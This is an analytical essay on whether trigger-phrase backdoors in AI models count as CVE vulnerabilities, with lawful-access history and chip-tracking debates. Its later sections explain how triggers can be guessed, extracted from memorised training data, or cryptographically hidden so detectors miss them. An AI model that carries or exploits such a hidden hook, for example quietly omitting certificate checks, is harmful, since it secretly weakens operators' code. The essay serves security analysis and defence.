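The general definition still applies. It doesn't require that a product was once clean, and rule 4.1.8 only gives permission, so a product that falls outside that rule isn't excluded. A CNA could find that the phrase lets somebody violate the bank's policy. If the CNA can't decide after a reasonable effort, rule 4.4.3 recommends that it assign a number anyway, so that people can refer to the problem.

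The word "may" allows two CNAs to reach opposite conclusions about the same hook while both follow the rules, even when somebody clearly modified the product.

### A supplier that judges its own hook

If the supplier is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), rule 4.2.1 of the CNA rules normally gives it the first chance to decide whether a problem in its own product is a vulnerability. This makes sense for an honest supplier, which knows the product best, but a supplier that planted a hook would also be the first to decide whether that hook is a vulnerability.

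How much this helps the supplier depends on whether the finding is already public. If it is public and the supplier refuses to assign a number or doesn't answer within 72 hours, the decision passes to a Root, an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs. If the Root finds a vulnerability, it must get another CNA to assign a number within 72 hours of learning about the refusal. In theory, the supplier can therefore delay the number by about six days.

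A private report gives the supplier more control. If the supplier replies that no vulnerability exists, the researcher must go through a dispute procedure. The researcher could instead publish the finding and use the faster route, but publication warns the supplier's customers and potential attackers at the same time.

Under Rule 4.1.1, other CNAs should agree with a supplier that admits a vulnerability, but no matching rule protects a supplier that denies one. The August version also requires every CNA to offer a way to request CVE numbers without accepting terms that restrict publication. A CNA that doesn't offer this loses its right to go first, so a supplier can't keep that right if it makes researchers sign a confidentiality agreement before it will look at their reports.

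A supplier's best remaining option may be to assign the CVE number and write a bland record, such as one that describes a planted phrase as an error in handling unusual text. Anyone can dispute a record's content, but they would have to know enough to see that it was misleading. This may soon matter more for AI, because CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, wants AI companies to play a bigger part in the CVE system.

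### Categories of weakness

A CVE record must also give the type or cause of the problem. CNAs usually take this from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), in which MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, lists general kinds of mistakes. A CVE record describes one instance of such a mistake in a particular product.

The broadest entry that covers hooks is MITRE's *CWE-912*, hidden functionality, which it defines as functionality that is absent from the documentation and specification and that users and administrators have no obvious way to reach. The entry includes hidden games and developers' shortcuts as well as sabotage, because even a harmless extra feature adds to what attackers can try to exploit. In one of MITRE's examples, a device's designer leaves in undocumented commands for analysing failed units, which only the designer is supposed to unlock. Attackers copy the code out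 of the device, work out the commands and use them to read and rewrite its memory. MITRE recommends removing hidden features that attackers can reach, using cryptography to protect any that the manufacturer wants to keep private, and documenting all interfaces.

Embedded malicious code (CWE-506) is a narrower entry under hidden functionality. MITRE describes a program that does something useful but "exploits rights of the program's user in a way the user does not intend". That description fits the bank's assistant, which abuses its permission to write code.

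A trapdoor, CWE-510, sounds even closer, but it matches only in part. MITRE defines it as hidden code that responds to a special input and lets the person who supplies that input get past the normal security checks. The assistant does respond to a special input, but the stranger doesn't have to bypass a security check to reach the payload. The assistant also lacks a privileged state in the ordinary sense.

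Juniper's fixed password is a hard-coded credential, which MITRE's *CWE-798* classes as a case of "Lack of Administrator Control over Security". That description would also fit a trigger phrase in a model's weights, but the phrase is a credential only by analogy because it doesn't establish anyone's identity.

The older entries mostly refer to "code", but MITRE's *CWE CATEGORY* page on weaknesses specific to AI explains that MITRE characterises most weaknesses by potentially insecure behaviour, whether this comes from design, code, configuration or data. An insecure behaviour that a model learned from data can therefore belong in an entry written for ordinary programs. In version 4.20, from April 2026, the AI category had four members, which cover slightly altered inputs that fool recognition systems, unchecked AI output, unsafe text in prompts, and insecure settings for running a model.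 None is named for a planted trigger. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) describes version 5.0, released on 28 October, which has 16 new weaknesses and lets an entry record the phase of AI development in which a weakness arises.

### "It works as designed"

A supplier caught with a planted phrase could defend itself as follows:

1. A vulnerability is a defect, and a defect is a departure from a product's design.
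2. The supplier decides what the design is.
3. The supplier designed the assistant to respond to the phrase.
4. Therefore the phrase is not a vulnerability.

The argument has legitimate uses. A documented feature shouldn't count as a vulnerability just because a customer dislikes it. If a programmer tells the assistant to skip the certificate check in a throwaway test and it does, the assistant is working properly.

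A vulnerability doesn't have to depart from a product's design. The CVE definition doesn't mention design, and the CVE catalogue contains many products that worked exactly as somebody designed them to. Some accepted credentials that their authors had written into them. MITRE's examples of these hard-coded credentials include a security appliance with a fixed password that gave attackers complete control, and a backup product whose fixed credentials "effectively serve as a back door".

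The supplier might answer that these were defects because strangers could use a password meant for staff, and that there would be no such defect if nobody but the supplier could ever use the assistant's phrase. This defence is much weaker than the original one, because the supplier now has to prove that nobody else can guess, extract or steal the phrase. MITRE thinks it "almost certain" that malicious users will get into an account protected by a hard-coded password. Even if the supplier could prove that nobody else can get the phrase, it would still have a power over the bank's code that the bank never granted.

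The supplier probably isn't the only party that decides what the design is, either. The bank bought the product described in the manual and the contract, and MITRE judges hidden functionality against documentation and specification. MITRE also places hidden functionality under the broader weakness "Incorrect Provision of Specified Functionality", which suggests that an undocumented extra is a failure to deliver what the supplier promised. A supplier can fairly object that no manual lists everything a program does, especially if the program is a language model. But that objection excuses only behaviour the supplier doesn't know about, so it doesn't cover a phrase the supplier trained into the model.

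Some companies reach a similar conclusion based on the nature of models rather than the supplier's intentions. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* includes poisoned training data among the failures that look like vulnerabilities but, in NVIDIA's view, don't fit the CVE definition. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) also places model poisoning outside traditional systems such as CVE, which developed around flaws that a patch or a new configuration can fix. Nobody can patch weights the way Juniper patched its password checker, but the CVE rules recommend assigning a number whether or not a fix is available, and rule 4.2.3 prevents a CNA from refusing simply because the product is an AI model.

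Looking only at applications can also leave a problem out of the catalogue. Suppose the phrase has already caused the assistant to write the bank's exchange-rate program without a certificate check. That program has an ordinary vulnerability, but the bank never released it, so under rule 4.2.10 it shouldn't get a number. The assistant is the only public product involved. If it doesn't get a number either, the catalogue won't record the problem, even though thousands of other customers may be using the same model.

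### The operator's implicit policy

The bank could make the opposite argument:

1. Any condition that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy is a vulnerability.
2. Every operator has an implicit policy that nobody may control its systems without its knowledge.
3. An undisclosed hook gives somebody that control.
4. Therefore every undisclosed hook is a vulnerability.

The CVE definition doesn't specify whose policy counts. If it means the supplier's own policy for the product, the supplier could write the hook into that policy, and the hook wouldn't violate it. MITRE's *CWE-507*, the entry for trojan horses, supports the bank's reading, because it refers to hidden code that violates "the intended security policy of the user or the system administrator". The bank's reading is also more sensible, since a policy that the supplier could secretly change wouldn't protect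 anyone from the supplier.

A better objection is that implicit policies can be stretched too far. After any unpleasant surprise, the bank could claim it had implicitly forbidden whatever happened. One way to limit such claims is to ask whether the bank would have refused if the outsider had openly asked for this power. A bank would refuse to let strangers switch off certificate checks, so it can fairly claim that its policy implicitly forbade this.

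The bank's conclusion is too broad, because Rule 4.1.2 excludes behaviour with no security impact. A bank would probably also refuse to let strangers make its assistant recite limericks, but a hidden limerick isn't a security problem. The conclusion should cover only undisclosed hooks whose payload affects security.

This restriction leaves some hard cases. The model that Lamerton and Roger trained to favour one politician encouraged users to act violently on his behalf. That is a serious harm, but no data leaks and no service stops working. The hook damages integrity only in the broad sense that somebody has tampered with the operator's answers, so a CNA could reasonably decide either way.

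The supplier's last objection is that this argument would make almost every product built on a language model vulnerable, since anyone who can get an instruction into a file may be able to steer an ordinary model through prompt injection. The bank can accept part of this, because CWE already has an entry for products that don't neutralise the text they put into prompts. But the bank can read about prompt injection before it buys the assistant and limit what the assistant may do, whereas it has no way of knowing that a particular phrase in a comment will weaken its code.

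The bank has the better argument because it relies on the wording of the CVE definition, while the supplier has to add a premise about design that the definition doesn't contain. The bank's argument also applies to a hook that the supplier never uses, because the definition covers what a condition allows, regardless of what anybody has done with it.

### Five versions of the coding assistant

The same model can be treated quite differently depending on how the hook got into it. In the table, the payload is the missing certificate check in every version except the one with the documented trigger.

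| Version | Is it a vulnerability? | Would it get a CVE number? |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned without the supplier's knowledge | Yes | Probably, with the supplier's cooperation |
| Planted secretly by the supplier | Yes, if the operator's implicit policy counts | Perhaps, most likely after publication and against the supplier's wishes |
| Altered by a redistributor | Yes, but only in the altered copy | Probably, under rule 4.1.8 |
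| Fitted with a documented test trigger | Not if the payload is harmless | Not if the payload is harmless |
| Built for research | Yes, in the ordinary sense | No, under rule 4.2.18 |

If someone poisoned the model without the supplier's knowledge, the supplier is a victim and will probably want to tell its customers. If it calls the trigger phrase a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree, and nobody has to settle whether the model was "modified". It's harder to decide how many CVE numbers to assign. Under the rules, products that are vulnerable because they share the same code get a single number, and products that don't share it should get separate ones. Fine-tuned versions of the assistant come from the same model but have different weights, and some may have lost the hook. When a CNA is unsure whether products share vulnerable code, the rules recommend separate numbers, which could produce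 hundreds of records for one poisoned model.

If the supplier planted the hook, the outcome depends on the dispute over design, because the supplier will say the phrase works as intended. A Root that accepts the bank's argument can have the hook numbered as embedded malicious code. If it isn't convinced that the phrase is malicious, it can still use the category "hidden functionality", which doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

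A model altered by a redistributor is the clearest case for rule 4.1.8, because somebody changed a clean original. CNAs have already treated ordinary software this way. In May 2026 an attacker published a malicious version of guardrails-ai, a toolkit for building AI applications, in the main public library of Python packages. CVELogic's *CWE 506* lists it as CVE-2026-45758. GCVE, another vulnerability database, shows a record that GitHub assigned after a JavaScript package was compromised in September 2025. That record is also classed as embedded malicious code.

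Both of these attackers released a bad version under the product's own name. The case is harder to classify when a stranger uploads an altered copy of the assistant under a new name. If people come to rely on the copy, it looks like a separate product. If the stranger made it only as bait, it is closer to the malicious code that rule 4.1.7 excludes. In either case, the record should name the altered copy rather than the original, because the original's supplier has done nothing wrong.

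**Documented test trigger.** Suppose the supplier publicly documents a phrase that makes the assistant reply with a fixed sentence, so that the bank can check that its monitoring works. The phrase has no security impact.

Disclosing the hook wouldn't keep it from being a vulnerability if the published phrase switched off certificate checks, for example to test whether the bank's reviewers were paying attention. Anyone who had read the manual could then put the phrase into a software library that the bank uses. Under rule 4.1.3.4, a CNA "may" disregard default settings that are consistently well documented and widely known, but under rule 4.1.3.3 it "should" count settings that enable direct exploitation, which is the stronger wording. A hook can therefore be a vulnerability without being a backdoor. A default password printed in a router's manual can be a vulnerability for the same reason.

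Rule 4.2.18 gives the example of WebGoat, a deliberately insecure web application for learning about security. Numbering its flaws would send security teams after problems that somebody put there as exercises. A research model that never leaves the laboratory should also stay out of the catalogue under rule 4.2.10. But neither rule makes the hook safe. If a company copied a published research model into a commercial assistant, the hook would no longer serve a research purpose there, and the exemption presumably wouldn't apply.

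Hooks that nobody planted don't fit any of the five versions. The main example is DeepSeek-R1's weaker code for customers in Tibet. The definition doesn't require intent, so the effect isn't excluded just because nobody planted it. A bigger problem is that the model also wrote vulnerable code fairly often when the prompt didn't mention Tibet. If writing insecure code were enough to make a model vulnerable, nearly every coding model would qualify. To count the effect as a vulnerability, a CNA would have to decide that the increase for Tibet is a separate weakness and that somebody can exploit it, although no attacker controls where a customer works. It might well put the responsibility on applications that use the code without checking it, since CWE lists that failure as one of its four AI-specific weaknesses.

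### CVE records for model weights

No CVE record appears to exist for a hook in a model's weights. The records for guardrails-ai and the JavaScript package concern code that programmers can read. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) used AI agents to sort records from 2021 to 2025 into those unrelated to AI, those involving the AI supply chain, and those involving attacks on AI itself. Maugeri says it is unclear whether the CVE system is ready for AI-related vulnerabilities.

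The CVE Program's working group on AI has concentrated on the software around models. According to CVE Board minutes, the group's draft guidance for organisations releasing AI products focuses on issues such as prompt injection and bugs in the code that loads model files. The group emphasised that most problems arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves. This is probably true of the problems reported so far, but it doesn't rule out counting a problem in the weights as a vulnerability.

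The rules explain much of the gap, because nearly all known planted hooks come from research. The research exemption covers *BadNets*, *Sleeper Agents* and Microsoft's edited models. A CNA would probably exclude Mithril Security's public demonstration too.

The best candidate for a vulnerability is Pliny the Liberator's text, which reportedly let users bypass the restrictions of DeepSeek-R1, a commercial model. DeepSeek could cite rule 4.1.6, under which the ability to bypass an inherently imperfect protection shouldn't normally count as a vulnerability. Models' restrictions are imperfect, and people regularly bypass them with prompts. But the rule makes an exception for a specific vulnerability in one implementation of a protection, and a response learned from planted text appears to be one.

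A hook with a low success rate could still get a CVE number, because the CVE Program holds that any public disclosure that meets its criteria should get one regardless of severity. Even the weakened hooks that survived further training in Zhan and colleagues' experiment could have qualified if the models had been public products.

The lack of a record in the CVE catalogue is weak evidence that a model has no hook. A bank that searched the catalogue for its assistant would find nothing whether the model had no hook, nobody had looked for one, or somebody had found one and a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) had decided that it didn't qualify.

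### The NIST and European definitions

The CVE system is voluntary, and its rules determine only whether a problem gets a CVE number. Other definitions of a vulnerability serve different purposes, so the same hook can meet one definition but not another.

The 2025 NIST guide by Vassilev and colleagues classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and by the stage at which they happen. In the guide's terms, an attacker who teaches the bank's assistant to leave out certificate checks after a certain phrase has carried out backdoor poisoning, a violation of integrity. If the phrase made the model drop its restrictions, the attacker's goal would be to enable misuse. Under this scheme, a poisoned model is a security matter whether or not weights count as code. But because the guide classifies attacks rather than product flaws, it can't settle whether a supplier that planted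 its own phrase has sold a defective product.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires suppliers to make AI systems classed as high-risk resistant to attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. It mentions data poisoning and the poisoning of pre-trained components, so it clearly covers a model that a stranger has tampered with. It applies much less clearly to a supplier's own hook, because the supplier isn't a third party. If a supplier planted a trigger phrase and a criminal later discovered it, Article 15 would address the criminal's use of the phrase more directly than the supplier's.

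Most coding assistants wouldn't count as high-risk under the EU AI Act, but a bank's system for judging whether people can repay a loan would. The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other European safety laws already regulate.

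The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is closer to the CVE approach. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw in a digital product that a cyber threat can exploit, and doesn't limit this to threats from third parties. It also requires products to protect data, commands and programs against manipulation that the user hasn't authorised, which is close to the bank's argument about its implicit policy. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers may not sell products with known exploitable vulnerabilities, and a supplier that planted a phrase knows about it.

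One part of the Act is already in force. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, starting with an early warning within 24 hours of learning about it. This rule makes sense for a poisoned assistant, but it would require a supplier that secretly used its own trigger phrase against a customer to report itself. In practice, someone else would have to discover the attack first.

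The Act doesn't cover every model. It defines software as computer code. A coding assistant with a model inside it surely qualifies, but lawyers could argue about whether a file of weights alone does. The Act largely exempts free, open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, which may include many of the altered copies in public model libraries. An assistant that the bank uses only through a website may also fall outside the Act, which covers remote services mainly when a product needs them to work.

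## Whether access can be kept to the intended party

A supplier that plants a secret phrase in a model could promise that only the right people will ever use it. Governments have made similar promises about telephones, cloud storage and computer chips. Their argument for deliberate access has four premises:

1. The key holder is legitimate.
2. The key holder can keep the key secret.
3. The mechanism adds no other weakness to the product.
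4. The key holder will stay within its authority.

If all four are true, the mechanism gives the right party the access it needs and gives no access to anyone else. But any one of them can be false while the others are true. For example, an honest police force may have its key stolen, or the holder of a well-guarded key may abuse it.

### The case for access

Police and intelligence agencies base their case for access on warrants, which let a judge authorise officers to search a suspect's house or tap a telephone. With end-to-end encryption, only the people in a conversation have the keys, so a company that receives a warrant can't hand over readable messages. American officials call this "going dark". They see their request for access as a way to keep using a power that the public accepted long ago.

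In the 1990s, the American government argued for the Clipper chip, a voluntary product that encrypted calls but let the government decrypt them. NIST (1994) argued that most people's calls and faxes had minimal protection, and that the chip would make them very secure while preserving lawful wiretaps. The British Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, makes a similar argument today. It maintains that its powers have strict safeguards, that it uses them only when necessary, and that public safety and privacy are compatible, as Singh reports in *Why Apple is challenging UK govt's demand for access*.

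In 2018, Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, technical directors at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ and its cyber security arm, set out the principles that access should be targeted, that governments shouldn't have unfettered access to people's data, and that the service provider should stay involved in each case. They were trying to answer the usual objections in advance, and their proposal is very different from a master key held by the government.

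### Legitimate to whom?

In January 2025 the Home Office served Apple with a technical capability notice concerning iCloud, Apple's online storage. Such a notice requires a company to maintain the means to carry out surveillance warrants. Apple normally holds the keys to iCloud backups and can answer warrants for them, but customers could turn on Advanced Data Protection, which leaves Apple without a key. In February Apple stopped offering this option to new customers in Britain. It repeated that it had never built a backdoor or master key and never would, according to IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order*.

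The Home Office has a strong claim to be a legitimate key holder in Britain, because Parliament passed the law behind the notice and agencies need a warrant to obtain anyone's data. But Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data* reports that the obligations applied to iCloud users everywhere. Its source is an August 2025 tribunal document that relied on "assumed facts", since the government would neither confirm nor deny that the notice existed. An American with no vote in Britain had little reason to accept the Home Office as a legitimate holder of the key to their backups. The US government also objected. Britain withdrew the notice and later issued one that covered only British users.

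Apple challenged the new notice in July 2026. In November the tribunal ruled that the Home Office must confirm it had issued a notice to Apple, but need not confirm every detail. A final hearing is expected in 2027, according to TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order*. Advanced Data Protection is still unavailable in Britain.

Limiting the notice to British users answers the American objection. The general objection remains, because once Apple has built a way into encrypted backups, every other government with power over Apple can ask for the same thing. Some of those governments have much weaker courts, and Britain can't choose which of them gets access next, even if its own access is legitimate.

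### Guarding the key

The agencies can point out that companies already guard powerful keys. Apple holds the keys to ordinary iCloud data, and software makers hold signing keys that could put any program on millions of computers. Most of these keys stay secret, but in 2023 intruders whom Microsoft linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to forge login credentials and read email at the US State Department and other organisations. Microsoft never established how they obtained it. A key for police access is probably harder to protect than a signing key, because people have to use it for every warrant.

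The designers of the Clipper chip took this problem seriously. Each chip had its own permanent unit key, and the government kept a copy in two parts at two agencies, so that neither agency could decrypt anything alone. This arrangement is called key escrow. Before a call, the chip sent a Law Enforcement Access Field, which *Matt Blaze’s Clipper attack* (1994) breaks down into three parts:

- a 32-bit number that identified the chip
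- the 80-bit key for this call, in a form that only the chip's unit key could decrypt
- a 16-bit checksum, a short number for detecting errors

The chip then encrypted the whole field with a family key that all the chips shared. An agency with a warrant could open the field with the family key and read the chip's number. It could then ask the two agencies for the parts of that chip's unit key and use them to recover the key for the call.

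Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way around this and described it in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994). The receiving chip wouldn't start a call without a valid access field. But it didn't have the sender's unit key, so it could only test the field's checksum and couldn't check whether the field contained the real key for the call. A user could therefore make up random fields until one passed, an attack that Metzger (1994), in *LEAF forgery*, called "idiotically simple". A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so this takes about 65,536 tries on average, or 44 minutes at 25 tries a second. An agency that tapped the call would find only meaningless numbers in the field.

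NIST replied that the government had known users could defeat the access feature, but only with "substantial time and trouble". It still thought the chip met its basic objective.

The flaw Blaze found let users shut the government out while still talking to people with ordinary Clipper chips. It didn't let a stranger listen to anyone's calls. People who cite the finding often get this backwards. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, for example, describes a flaw that allowed unauthorised access through the backdoor. The four premises assume that the access will work when the key holder needs it, and Blaze showed that this wasn't true for the people the government most wanted to hear. Careful criminals could have opted out, while ordinary customers would have carried the risk that someone might steal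 the escrowed keys.

### What else the mechanism lets in

An access mechanism can weaken a system even if nobody steals the key. *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) gives three reasons in its analysis of proposals to require government access to encrypted data. First, modern encryption often uses a fresh key for each conversation and then deletes it, so that an intruder who breaks in later can't read old messages. Guaranteed access requires some way of recovering those keys. Second, access makes systems more complicated, and complicated systems have more bugs. Third, whoever stores the access keys becomes an obvious target. The paper concludes that requiring such access would do more damage in 2015 than in the 1990s because so much more depended on the internet.

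The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires American telephone companies to design their networks so that they can carry out court-ordered wiretaps. As a sensible safeguard, it also requires a company employee to take part in activating any tap inside the company's premises, so the police can't do it alone.

The public learned in 2024 that Salt Typhoon, a group that American officials link to the Chinese government, had broken into several of these companies. That November, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA jointly reported that the intruders had stolen call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. They had also copied some information that was subject to court-ordered requests from law enforcement. A foreign intelligence service could use such information to learn which of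 its agents the Americans were watching.

The statement doesn't establish that the intruders got in through the wiretap systems. They may have broken in by ordinary means and found the wiretap information once inside. Salt Typhoon is therefore good evidence that access systems hold information worth stealing, but weaker evidence that CALEA gave the intruders a way in. In a clearer case, unknown intruders secretly switched on the wiretapping functions in Vodafone's Greek network in 2004 and 2005 and listened to about 100 people, including the prime minister. The manufacturer had built those functions for lawful use.

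The American government changed its advice after Salt Typhoon. In December 2024, CISA told senior officials and other likely targets to use only end-to-end encrypted communications, which make FBI warrants harder to carry out.

### Staying within authority

A legitimate key holder can misuse its access even if the key is secure. In an opinion made public in 2023, the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court described more than 278,000 improper FBI searches of a database of intercepted foreign communications, including searches for crime victims, protesters and political donors. The FBI already had the data, so the case involved misuse of lawful access rather than a built-in hook.

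The same case also shows that oversight can work, since auditors found the searches by reviewing records of who had looked for what. Any deliberate access mechanism needs a similar log, kept by someone other than the key holder. Secret orders make oversight much harder. Until the ruling of November 2026, the Home Office wouldn't admit it had issued a notice, so the public couldn't debate whether the notice's terms were reasonable.

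A model's weights don't record how it is used. If a supplier gave investigators a phrase that unlocked a bank's coding assistant, the bank could save every prompt and still not know which one contained the phrase.

The key holder's authority can also expand lawfully. A parliament may authorise access for terrorism cases and later extend it to tax fraud. Because the mechanism already exists, the extension requires only a new law.

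### Location checks and remote disabling in Nvidia chips

Since 2025, American politicians have been arguing with Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, about access to hardware. Export rules restrict sales of Nvidia's best chips to China, but smugglers get around them. *The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's defence of proposed new rules, estimates that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024.

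The first version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have required advanced chips for export to have a means of verifying their location. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law says the Senate version also required two government departments to study ways to change how illicitly acquired chips work. This could mean slowing them down or switching them off.

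On 5 August 2025, a week after China's government summoned Nvidia to explain itself, the company published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* in English and Chinese, according to BusinessLIVE's *Nvidia urges US against location verification, reiterates its chips have no backdoors* (2025). Nvidia denies that its chips contain any of these things and cites Clipper as a warning. It argues that a single built-in control would help attackers, since its chips are in medical scanners and air-traffic radar. It compares a remote kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Nvidia makes an exception for optional software that the user controls.

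The Action Fund replies that the bill calls for nothing like Clipper. One way to comply is for a trusted server to send the chip a message and time the answer, which only the chip's built-in key could have produced. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 0.8 milliseconds or less proves that the chip is at most 80 kilometres away. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but can't make it seem closer without copying its key to a machine near the server. The method needs only a software update and reveals nothing about the chip's work.

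Critics rightly note that signals in real networks take indirect routes and wait in queues, so a chip that is where its owner says it is may appear to be elsewhere. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law also fears that an attacker who broke the mechanism could locate chips in sensitive military or government systems.

A location check is much less dangerous than a remote off switch. It isn't strictly a hook, because it doesn't change what the chip does. The key may be equally hard to protect in both cases, but a stranger who stole the key to a location check could find out roughly where some chips are, while one who stole the key to an off switch could stop the scanners in a hospital. The argument in Nvidia's post is persuasive against off switches but much weaker against location checks.

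The Action Fund overstates its case when it claims that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches. The version in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) states only that nothing in it directs the Commerce Secretary to require one, so a manufacturer could still build one voluntarily. Nor does it direct the Secretary to require location checks that need physical changes to the chip. The amendment defines security mechanisms to include site inspections as well as signals.

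The dispute over whether location checks are feasible is largely settled. An industry association that includes Nvidia called the requirements potentially unworkable in March 2026, but Bill Foster, a congressman co-sponsoring the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, and never in writing, that they could certainly comply. Nvidia hasn't confirmed this, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). The company had already built optional software that estimates a chip's location from signal delays, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling* (December 2025).

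On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that some overseas cloud companies would have to use this software, CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports. For those companies, the software no longer meets the condition in Nvidia's post that it be optional. That week, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to a Senate committee that smugglers had taken computers containing Nvidia chips to China, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

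A smuggler can still disconnect a chip, and the check then shows only that the chip isn't responding. Under the June 2026 text, the Commerce Department could require companies to report when this happens.

Congress hadn't passed the bill by early December 2026. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reports that the bill might become part of the annual defence act. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require every advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting. Whoever issued the licences could keep a chip from connecting by refusing to renew its licence. Supporters of location checks aren't asking for this, but they can't guarantee that others won't ask for it.

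### Guessing a trigger

Suppose a supplier gives its own engineers a secret phrase for the bank's coding assistant and keeps it from everyone else. The phrase consists of three tokens chosen at random from a vocabulary of 100,000. The number of possible phrases is

100,000 × 100,000 × 100,000 = 10¹⁵

or a million billion. Someone with a copy of the weights who could test a million phrases a second would need almost 32 years to try them all, and about 16 years on average to find the right one. A million a second is generous, because each guess means running the model and checking what it does. If a guess cost a hundredth of a cent, trying every phrase would cost $100 billion. Even so, the phrase is far weaker than the 80-bit keys in the Clipper chip, which had about 1.2 billion times as many possibilities.

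The real number of guesses is smaller because a model learns to respond to a pattern, so fragments and misspellings of a trigger often work too. Suppose the assistant responds whenever any two of the three tokens are correct and in the right place. For each of the three positions, there are then 99,999 phrases with only that token wrong. With the exact phrase, this makes

3 × 99,999 + 1 = 299,998

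phrases that work. One random guess in 3.3 billion now succeeds, and at a million a second that takes about 56 minutes on average. If a single correct token were enough, an attacker could find it in a fraction of a second.

Attackers can also test many phrases at once. If the model reacts to a trigger in the middle of other text, one run on a 1,000-token document tests all 998 sequences of three consecutive tokens in it. People also rarely choose tokens at random. A phrase like "settlement bridge, second edition" is easy to remember because it consists of common words, so an attacker can leave out most of the vocabulary.

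An attacker may be able to extract the trigger from the model instead of guessing it. Language models memorise some of their training text, especially unusual passages that are repeated, and the examples that teach a trigger are often both unusual and repetitive. With the right prompts, a model may reproduce some of these examples, including the trigger. Microsoft's scanner uses this leakage, and an attacker could too.

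The supplier can slow down attempts to guess the trigger phrase on a hosted model by limiting how many requests each customer makes. It can't do this with open weights, which an attacker can test in private. Every use of the phrase also exposes it. If an engineer puts it in a file, anyone who can read that file can copy the phrase into another.

### A hook that needs a signature

Developers can use cryptography to build a hook that people can't activate by guessing or by copying old triggers into new inputs. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company is dishonest and plans to sell applicants guaranteed approval by telling each buyer to make a tiny change to their application, such as altering the last digits of the loan amount.

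The company uses a digital signature. The owner of a secret signing key can calculate a signature for any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. In a toy version, the public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, and the signing key is 7. To sign the message 4, the owner multiplies seven 4s together to get 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, which is 16. To check this signature, anyone can multiply three 16s together to get 4,096, divide by 33 and confirm that the remainder is 4. With numbers this small, a forger could try all the possibilities. Real schemes use enormous numbers and scramble the message first, and nobody has a practical way to forge their signatures.

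Goldwasser and colleagues treat each input to the model as a message m followed by a candidate signature s. They attach a signature check to the original model:

- If s is a valid signature of m, give the answer the company wants.
- Otherwise, give the original model's answer.

In the toy version, suppose the details of an application reduce to the number 4, the valid signature for 4 is 16, and the check uses the last two digits of the amount as the signature. The model then approves a request for $250,016 no matter who submits it, but evaluates a request for $250,017 as usual.

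A hook is called *undetectable* if no efficient program can tell the altered model from an honest one, where "efficient" means that the running time doesn't grow too fast as the problem gets larger. In the black-box version of this definition, the program can only submit inputs and look at the answers, while in the white-box version it can also read the weights. The signature hook is undetectable in the black-box sense because the two models differ only on inputs with a valid signature, and anyone who found such an input without the signing key would have forged a signature. Having the whole altered model doesn't make forgery feasible, because the model contains only the public key. But someone who can read the model might well notice the attached signature check, which the proof doesn't claim to hide.

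A hook is *non-replicable* if seeing it in use doesn't help anyone activate it on a new input. For example, applicants who had bought 50 approvals could compare all their applications and still be unable to forge a 51st, because each application needs a different signature. An ordinary trigger phrase is replicable, because anyone who sees it used once can add it to a new input.

The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cryptographers can build signatures from any such function. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most modern cryptography depends on them, so the assumption is about as safe as any in the field. A later proof in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) assumes strongly unforgeable signatures, for which a forger can't produce even a second valid signature on a message that already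 has one.

Goldwasser and colleagues also built a hook that is undetectable in the white-box sense, but they could not keep it exclusive to the company that plants it. It works in a simple kind of network whose first layer consists of random numbers. The dishonest company picks numbers that look random but hide a secret pattern, and adding that pattern to any input flips the answer. Finding the pattern in the weights would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that the proof assumes are hard. But anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the pattern, then use it to flip the answer for any other input.

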